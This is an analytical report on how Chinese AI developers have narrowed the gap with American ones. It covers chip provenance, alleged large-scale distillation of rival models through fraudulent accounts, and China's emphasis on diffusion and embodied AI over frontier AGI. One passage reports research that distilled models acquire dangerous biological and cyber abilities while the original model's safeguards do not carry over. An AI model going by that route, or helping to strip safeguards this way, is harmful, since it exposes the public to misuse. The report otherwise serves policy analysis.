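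Moonshot AI did not claim that its Kimi K3 model was unusually cheap to train. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, nearly three times as many as V3 uses. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, but K3 was the slowest model in the comparison. When Moonshot released K3, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% and those of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell 35.1%, which suggests that investors saw K3 more as a new competitor than as a threat to chip sales. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand.

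*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan Junjie, founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, said the company's M4 model had become 55 times as efficient overall in two months. The figure covers a redesign of the whole system, including how it uses storage drives, so it isn't comparable with the yearly estimates for training. Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint.

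Some of the progress may come from better chips rather than better methods. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training begins, a computer fills a model with random starting values, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. In six models released since April 2026, the traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation of chips. The paper acknowledges that the traces show which hardware created the starting values and do not prove that the same chips did the training. If they did, an analyst who assumed that these companies had only older chips would overestimate how efficient their methods are.

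DeepSeek also plans to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips to train its next model, V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) reported in June that Huawei chips had already helped refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with the harder task of full training. Huxiu thinks the main difficulty is keeping tens of thousands of chips communicating and recovering from faults, and does not expect the full results to be clear until 2028. Until then, outsiders will have little basis for estimating what share of peak speed the Ascend chips reach in training, and an estimate based on Nvidia's chips could be badly wrong.

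## Training on a rival's model outputs

A developer that builds an unusually good model with few chips may have better methods than its competitors, or it may have trained on answers from a competitor's model. An analyst cannot tell which by comparing capability with compute. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a developer keeps its own methods but needs continued access to a competitor's model to keep learning from it.

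### How distillation works

Engineers first used distillation to make their own models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on 2006 work on "model compression". *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, describes it as transferring knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. People now call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

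Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives scores of 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and −1 for car. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

probability of option i = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ T) over all options)

where z is the score and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the teacher is 95% sure of dog, with 5% for wolf and 0.1% for car. At T = 3 the figures are 68%, 25% and 7%. An ordinary training label would be just "dog". From the softened probabilities the student also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf and not much like a car, so it gets more out of each photograph.

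A competitor usually sees only the text a language model produces, not the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Developers therefore train the student model on the teacher model's written answers or on its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it produces before answering. The student learns to predict this text one token at a time, as it would any other text.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

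### What a student learns cheaply

DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples to fine-tune its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters. It also used them to train smaller open-weight models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Student (Qwen 32B) | Teacher (R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.2% | 65.9% |

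On both tests the student reached 87% of its teacher's score. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled model did significantly better on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models would need enormous computing power to learn this way and might still do worse than distilled models.

This may be because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning works only if some of the 16 answers in a group score higher than others. If a small model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of groups will contain a right answer. In the rest, every answer scores the same, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Distillation instead trains the small model on a worked solution every time.

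Distillation works best for skills the student model can almost perform already. It does not replace the long first stage of training, which Alibaba had paid for before DeepSeek began. Reasoning traces also contain only a small part of what a large model has learned about the world, so a student is likely to miss many obscure facts. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accepted that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

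A model trained on a rival's outputs can gain abilities in subjects those outputs barely cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when its training examples contained little about them, and that the original model's safeguards did not carry over. An analyst therefore can't infer all of a distilled model's abilities from the questions its developer asked the rival's model.

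### Why the student's compute is misleading

If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Training V3 took more than 4,000 times as many operations.

The answers are also cheap to buy. Four billion tokens would cost about $9,000 at the price DeepSeek charged for R1, or $240,000 at OpenAI's price for o1-preview. A company spreads the cost of developing a model over all its customers, so someone who buys answers pays only a tiny part of that cost.

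An analyst who doesn't know about the teacher will attribute the saving to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train but performs as if it had taken 10²⁵. The analyst concludes that the developer's methods are five times as efficient as the average, and predicts that with five times as many chips it would build a model that performs as if it had taken 5 × 10²⁵. If the advantage came from a teacher at the 10²⁵ level, the prediction is far too high, because with five times the chips the developer could reach that level by itself and the teacher's answers would add much less.

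### The accusations

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reports. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission.

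In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million more in about six weeks, according to Euronext. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
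| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days |

If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 755 billion tokens, or 5% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But the number of exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its distillation experiment. Anthropic says that fewer than 151 million exchanges are enough to improve a student model significantly.

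The counts do not show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work, saving at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. The counts also leave out any use that Anthropic did not detect. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind the figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

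The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

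The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too recent even for the period they give. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list cannot explain how the original R1 was trained.

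### The argument over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

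Xian's answer is good evidence that Fable 5 was not the source of most of K3's ability, since the long first stage of training must have begun earlier. It doesn't rule out training on Fable 5's outputs at a late stage. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so training it on a million examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that in a little over two hours. Collecting the examples and testing the result would take longer, but two weeks might be enough.

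The security agencies repeated the claim about Fable 5. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as targeting Anthropic's Opus models. The only developer it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have had other evidence, but what they published does not establish whether the claim is true.

The same arithmetic weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for chip controls, that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Even 151 million examples would occupy those thousand chips for only two weeks. Chips matter much more for building a student model good enough to learn from the examples, and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

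### Replies and government action

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded on the industry's behalf in September. It called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted. The ministry had said in July that many American companies trained on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) raised a related objection, that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over books.

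Whether distillation is theft is a separate question from how much it helps. Washington has mostly dealt with the first.

- In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require the government to assess model extraction, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House memo followed a day later.
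- In July American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Reuters reports that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.
- In October members of both parties proposed federal guidance on defending models, as Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes.
- On 20 November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

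*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the April bill.

### How much of the progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

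The timing gives some support to the second view. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, uses Epoch AI's capability index to measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The security agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the activity they describe. Chinese developers could have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, but then the evidence that distillation was the main cause would be missing. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing does not show what caused it and that Chinese engineering gains are real.

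Since then the alleged exchanges have grown from 16 million to about 190 million, while the lag has stayed near eight months. If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, one might expect the gap to have narrowed. But models trained on the summer's exchanges may not have appeared yet, and distillation may have kept the lag steady while the Americans sped up.

DeepSeek's published research is stronger evidence of independent skill. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first attempt at R1, learned to reason without any worked examples, so those skills cannot have come from a teacher model's traces at that stage. The underlying V3 model might still have picked up something from American models' answers in its training text. The experiment therefore shows that DeepSeek had a working method of its own, but it doesn't rule out that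 DeepSeek also used someone else's.

The belief that a rival "must have copied us" can be mirror imaging. An analyst might reason that a Chinese company must have taken a result from American companies because it had fewer chips than they needed to reach it. The analyst is then assuming that the American way to reach the result is the only one. Anthropic's account records are a different kind of evidence because they concern what Chinese companies did. But they show only that a company collected answers, and not how much those answers improved its model. Only the model's developer can measure that, by training the same model with and without the answers.

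People can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic argues that outsiders who don't know about distillation take fast Chinese progress as proof that clever engineers can get around a shortage of chips. That would be an overcorrection, crediting the rival with a secret method when it had trained on the outputs of another developer's model. Both explanations can be partly true, as with the Soviet bomb, which relied on stolen designs and capable engineers.

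### Whether a follower can lead

A model trained only to imitate another cannot gain abilities the other lacks, and its developer has to wait for the other model's release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, but it still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. If American developers keep a model in-house for three months before releasing it, and a follower needs another four months to copy it, the follower stays seven months behind the best model in existence. The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

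This limit applies to imitation, but developers can go further by keeping only the teacher's best answers. If a teacher solves a problem a quarter of the time, asking it 16 times gives a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁶) of at least one right answer. When a program can check the answers, the developer can train the student only on solutions that work, so the student may become more reliable than its teacher. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, training on the best answers from an earlier version of the model before adding more reinforcement learning.

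A developer can also train a model on the outputs of several rival models. The security agencies say that Chinese companies tried to take the best features of each American model. A model trained on outputs from Claude, GPT and Gemini could do better overall than any one of them without exceeding the best of them on any single task.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both of which need a lot of compute. A follower that distils a skill using a few thousand chip-hours can use the rest of its chips for original research, which might help it to lead. Or it might get used to waiting for the next American model and let its own research decline. The outcome depends on how the company is run and can't be predicted from the number of exchanges it has collected.

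No Chinese model has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. Dependence on distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, would explain this, but so would a shortage of chips. The record so far is therefore consistent with the claim that distillation lets a rival follow but not lead, though it does not test that claim.

### If access to the teacher ends

If American companies managed to block a rival from using their models, the rival would keep its trained weights and every answer it had saved, so its existing models would not get worse. The effect would appear in later models, and its size would depend on how much distillation had been contributing.

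If distillation acts as a multiplier m on the follower's effective compute, and the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold a year (fourfold from chips and threefold from better methods), then losing distillation would add ln m ÷ ln 12 years to the follower's lag.

| Multiplier lost | Added lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |

A developer now eight months behind would fall to 11 months behind in the mildest case and 19 in the worst. If it depended on its teacher model for skills it could not develop at all, the lag would keep growing. An analyst should therefore estimate separately what a rival's current model can do and how good a model the rival could build unaided, and testing the current model helps only with the first estimate.

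The loss would probably be partial. Developers can train on the outputs of American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. They can also train on the outputs of other Chinese models, as Qwen was trained on R1's. A company that makes its own model harder to distil may only send the follower to a competitor's, which Anthropic says happened when Z.ai gave up on Fable.

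Claude now summarises its reasoning before answering, which makes the text less useful for training rival models, and Anthropic has tightened its account checks. If Chinese models stay about eight months behind as such measures spread, distillation probably mattered less than Washington believes. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the further restrictions on chip sales to China that the United States announced in November 2026 could also cause it.

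## Pursuing different goals with AI

Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. How much this gap matters depends partly on whether Chinese developers are trying to build the same thing. Many Americans assume that both countries want to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and that both expect to reach it by scaling language models.

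The assumption combines a goal with a method, and a rival could differ on either. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals has a different goal, diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use across an economy or armed force. A scientist who expects AGI to come from imitating the brain shares the American goal but prefers a different method. Embodied AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines, can serve either goal. A robot may fill a vacancy on a production line while its designers hope it will learn to think by acting in the physical world.

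Commentators often treat differences in goals and differences in technical methods as a single "Chinese approach" to AI, which leads to mistakes. For example, a professor in Beijing who dismisses language models may want AGI as much as anyone in California.

### The AI Plus targets

China's State Council, or cabinet, set out its policy on AI diffusion in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), AI Plus for short. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The cabinet wants AI to help breed crops, diagnose patients, inspect workplaces for safety and look after old people.

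| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Penetration of new smart devices and AI agents above 70% |
| 2030 | The same rate above 90% |
| 2035 | China has "fully entered" an intelligent economy and society |

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances, wearables and robots. The cabinet did not define "penetration" where it set the targets, so the rate could rise a lot just because people replace old phones. Companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026, according to the Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

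Foreign readers can easily mistake what the 70% refers to. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on China's industrial policy for AI, applies the figure to the "deep integration" of AI with the six fields. The cabinet did ask for deep integration by 2027, but set no number for it. An analyst who relied on the essay would expect far more change in Chinese industry than the official target requires.

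Local governments carry out much of China's AI policy, and their subsidies show what they value. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use.

### What the adoption figures measure

Ordinary people in China have taken up AI quickly. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives an official count of 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) puts the figure at 89%, but its survey was later and covered only adults who were online. The difference in groups explains part of the gap, since the 602 million make up about 54% of internet users.

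Figures for businesses vary even more. Four appear in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), the Global Times report, the newsletter China Innovation Watch, and Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026).

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National planning agency, late 2026 | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries | Over 80% |
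| Industry ministry, December 2026 | Larger manufacturers that have adopted AI | Over 30% |
| IDC, a research firm, 2025 | Industrial companies using AI and agents | 47.5% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Surveyed companies with AI agents in their IT departments | 81% |

IDC and the ministry appear to have measured different things, since their figures would otherwise imply an implausible fall of about a third in Chinese industry's use of AI in a year. IDC's figure for 2024 was only 9.6%, and the large jump to its 2025 figure deserves scrutiny, according to China Innovation Watch. The planning agency was also already citing the 2025 figure in August of that year. KPMG's result is more useful because it includes a comparison. In its worldwide sample, 69% of companies had agents in their IT departments, so China leads by only 12 percentage points.

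None of these figures measures whether AI makes a company more productive. In 2025 the consulting firm Accenture found that fewer than one in 10 Chinese companies had become more productive by adopting AI, according to the headline of Yicai Global's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*. A year later, 88% of companies that had piloted AI had moved beyond the trial stage, up from 46%. Few of them had improved their financial results much, according to Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*.

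The amount of AI a company uses can be a poor guide to how much it benefits. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes how ZTE, a telecommunications company, uses more than 80 AI agents to run a warehouse at a factory in Nanjing. At night, one agent reads the next day's orders and has machines move the necessary parts closer to the production lines. ZTE reports that the distance travelled to collect materials fell from over 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. This is a 60% cut, but it saves only about eight kilometres a day. The plant's supply chain uses more than nine billion tokens daily. The agents may save money in other ways, but an analyst who counted agents or tokens would learn little about how much they save.

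Local officials in China win promotion partly through visible results in fields that the central government favours, so they have reason to overstate AI use. But surveys by foreign companies also found high use. Chinese companies seem to be adopting AI fast, though most have probably yet to earn much from it.

### Why diffusion might matter more than the best model

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, while American ones focus on AGI. Many Chinese developers give their models away and charge for services built around them. By early 2026 people had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

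Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire make a broader economic case in an April 2026 working paper, which calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward". According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, *The AI Race Goes Global*, the United States treats AI mainly as a tool for office work because it has a service economy and private investors. China already makes and exports goods on an enormous scale, so it can gain more by using AI in production.

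Their main example is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, a centre of the car industry, invested 200 million yuan to bring the company there. The Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. These production figures do not show how much useful work the robots do. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says robot hands still cannot match human ones and UBTECH's robots need much more improvement.

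Chen calls diffusion the "end game" but still thinks the frontier matters. In the same interview, Chen describes breakthroughs in the underlying models as arguably the most important factor, since a model that understood the physical world would solve many of the robots' problems. The claim is that having the best model does not guarantee that a country will get it into use. This is easier to defend than the claim that China has left the AGI race, and people who cite the paper should not confuse the two.

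### Robots that learn by acting

Many Chinese scientists hope that embodied AI will also lead to general intelligence. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), on how this might work. Developers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images. They add a world model, a program that predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action, and then give the system hands and feet. The system acts, compares the result with its prediction, and adjusts its model before trying again.

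Embodied AI is attractive because it offers a new supply of data. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that text is limited to what people have already written down, while a machine that acts can keep producing new experience. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes similar hopes among many leading Chinese scientists.

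American developers also talk about AI that improves itself, but they usually mean AI that writes code and does research to produce its successor. That loop can run much faster than one that depends on robots' physical actions, because developers can run thousands of copies of a code-testing program at once if they have enough chips. A robotics centre in Shanghai planned to collect 10 million records of physical actions by the end of 2025. If each attempt at a task made one record, a hundred robots making one attempt a minute around the clock would need about 70 days.

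Officials have supported embodied AI with growing enthusiasm. The premier included it in the annual government work report for the first time in March 2025. Five days earlier, Beijing's city government had announced plans to put about 10,000 robots to work by 2027 and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

China's official reasons for backing embodied AI are mostly economic. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, points to a growing labour shortage, rising wages and the government's wish to keep whole supply chains in China. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, likewise see the technology as a possible answer to slow growth and an ageing population, though they add that it could help China in a race to AGI. Qian thinks officials who back embodied AI are probably thinking of the shrinking workforce rather than self-improving machines.

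The number of robots in China is poor evidence of whether its government believes in this route to AGI, because the government would want robots anyway. Hannas and colleagues also counted research papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025 and found that output rose after early 2023. The twelve most productive institutions together published about 200 papers, with Tsinghua University first at 43. The count covers only embodied AI, so it cannot show whether the field is catching up with research on language models. The researchers themselves caution that the work may lead only to better robots.

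### Chinese scientists who doubt language models

Some scientists go further and argue that larger language models will never be enough. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier CSET paper, collects statements by ten prominent researchers. Zhu Songchun, who directs a general AI institute in Beijing, compares work on such models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a system from artificial neurons that fire in timed pulses, as brain cells do.

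To check whether research matched the statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's own database and 43 on the web. They discarded 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63, and chose 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of language models.

The researchers picked the 24 papers because they fitted the theme, which can show that such research exists but not how common it is. They did not count how many Chinese scientists expect scaling to work. Several of the papers are about improving language models, with titles about fine-tuning them efficiently or adapting them to specialist subjects. The 24 also include work by Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI and built some of China's largest language models.

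The ten scientists also disagree with one another. Zhu thinks scaling cannot produce general AI. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argued that scaling alone might not be enough, but said it "still has a long way to go", meaning that there was more to gain from it. Some of the criticisms now look outdated. Zhu complained that language models lacked mathematical reasoning, but in the month the paper came out DeepSeek released R1, whose training method had made a model far better at mathematics.

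American scientists have made most of the same criticisms, as Hannas and colleagues acknowledge, yet nobody concludes that the United States has given up on language models. The best evidence that China's approach differs is its government policy. In 2023, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired systems, and the national cabinet's AI Plus policy supports exploring several technical routes. But four of the first five items in the relevant part of the Beijing plan concerned language models. China appears to be adding other approaches to the American one, and CSET's evidence does not show how much money goes to each.

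### Evidence that China wants AGI too

The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have both said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling language models, according to American Affairs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his company was betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound. Alibaba's Wu has given a speech about the path to superintelligence.

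Such quotations can easily mislead, as Zhipu's case shows. American Affairs cites the company's chief executive as a believer in scaling, and Qian cites the same person for the plan to give AI hands and feet. Hannas and colleagues cite its founder among the critics of language models. All three descriptions could be accurate, since a company can scale its models now and expect to need robots later. But an analyst who read only one of them would have a firm but incomplete idea of Zhipu's goals.

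The government's goal is harder to establish, partly because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reads the 2017 national plan as calling general AI a key to world leadership. Qian thinks the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but not in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. In that plan, the government promised to explore ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* and listed general-purpose models separately, so it presumably meant something more ambitious.

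CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* calls AGI a goal of China's national government and describes a race with the United States. Qian prefers the phrase "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the Five-Year Plan's summary does not mention AGI and officials still prioritize practical uses. However, scientists who want AGI have the leadership's attention. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

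In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. The essay is hard to reconcile with the belief that Chinese leaders see AI only as better factory equipment. But a leader who takes an intelligence explosion seriously might want either to start one first or to stop anyone from starting one, and the warning is consistent with both goals.

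China is also planning to spend heavily on AI infrastructure. In AI Plus, the cabinet calls for very large computing clusters, and the government has been building a network of eight computing hubs since 2022. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of financing for the AI industry, which covers much more than chips. Brookings puts the AI spending that four American companies announced for 2026 alone at $650 billion. Compute is useful for both goals, because a country that wants AI agents in every factory needs a lot of chips to run them. An analyst can therefore learn little about the owner's goal from a large new data centre without knowing what its chips are used for.

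Actions may be a better guide than statements. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. People in Silicon Valley would call this early self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term, and the institute presented its work as support for AI Plus. Qian does not think they were hiding anything. Automated coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers have little reason to use American vocabulary for it. An analyst who searched their announcements for mentions of AGI would miss this work.

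### Preference or shortage

China might emphasise diffusion because its leaders think it is the best use of AI, or because its developers cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier. A preference for diffusion should last even if chips become easier to get. But if the shortage is the reason, relaxing American export controls could lead Chinese companies to turn quickly to larger training runs.

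The dates suggest that China's focus reflects preference rather than a response to US chip controls, at least for robots and factories. *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung 2025) traces the state's push into robotics to 2015. That same year, the government first mentioned AI in a national policy document, with an emphasis on cars, factories and homes. The United States did not impose its broad controls on AI chips until October 2022.

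The belief that robots are the way to reach AGI is harder to date. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, but the official support that Hannas and colleagues list begins in May 2023, a few months after the chip controls. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and set off worldwide interest in AGI, so the timing doesn't show whether the controls or that interest led to the support. Qian suspects that scarcity made the theory more attractive. A scientist with few chips but many factories nearby has good reason to favour an account of intelligence in which factories matter more. Brookings gives both the shortage and policy as causes.

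Beijing's response when chips become available is better evidence. After Washington relaxed its controls on one of Nvidia's more powerful chips, the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers. A government in a desperate hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken the chips. Beijing might still want AGI but think a secure domestic supply is worth a delay. Chinese developers, however, complain of shortages, and smugglers find plenty of buyers. The government and the companies may want different things, and an analyst who asks what "China" wants will overlook this difference.

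A more precise test would look at how a company uses additional chips. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips uses 40% of them to build better models, then obtains 50,000 more. If it puts 40,000 of the new chips into model building, the shortage had been holding that work back. If it puts in only 10,000, it was already doing about as much of that work as it wanted. The test is fair only if the new chips suit training as well as they suit serving customers, and outsiders would need the company's records to carry it out.

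### How Chinese observers see American aims

Chinese observers can also misjudge American goals. According to Qian, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI to solve practical problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. American companies do talk about superintelligence, but OpenAI also serves about a billion users, and Anthropic spends much of its compute budget on customers, many of whom want help with ordinary programming.

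Ren's remark is closer to a stereotype than to mirror imaging, since he makes the Americans seem more different from the Chinese than they are. Mirror imaging would lead a Chinese official to the opposite mistake of assuming that American companies mainly want to sell tools to industry, as many Chinese companies do. The official might then dismiss the American companies' talk of superintelligence as advertising, which could be dangerous if they are serious about building it.

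Qian suggests that the United States and China have each come to expect the kind of AGI that suits the resources they already have. Americans have plenty of chips and expect AGI to come from software, while the Chinese have factories and expect AGI to need a body. If Qian is right, neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

### What each measure misses

A benchmark for frontier models shows what the best system can do, but most of the economic benefit depends on how widely people use AI. As a rough guide,

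benefit = gain where people use AI × share of work in which they use it

Suppose the best American models raise output by 30% wherever people use them, and people use them in 20% of all work, for a total gain of 6%. If weaker Chinese models raise output by 20% but people use them in half of all work, the total gain is 10%. The United States would rank first on the benchmark in both capability and progress, although China had gained more. Under these conditions, an eight-month lag matters little, especially if a typical company takes years to reorganise its work around AI.

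This formula assumes that each use of AI adds a little to the total. But some capabilities matter even if only one organisation has them. One is hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models. An intelligence agency needs only one model that can break into a well-defended network, and the number of Chinese warehouses running AI agents doesn't indicate whether it has one.

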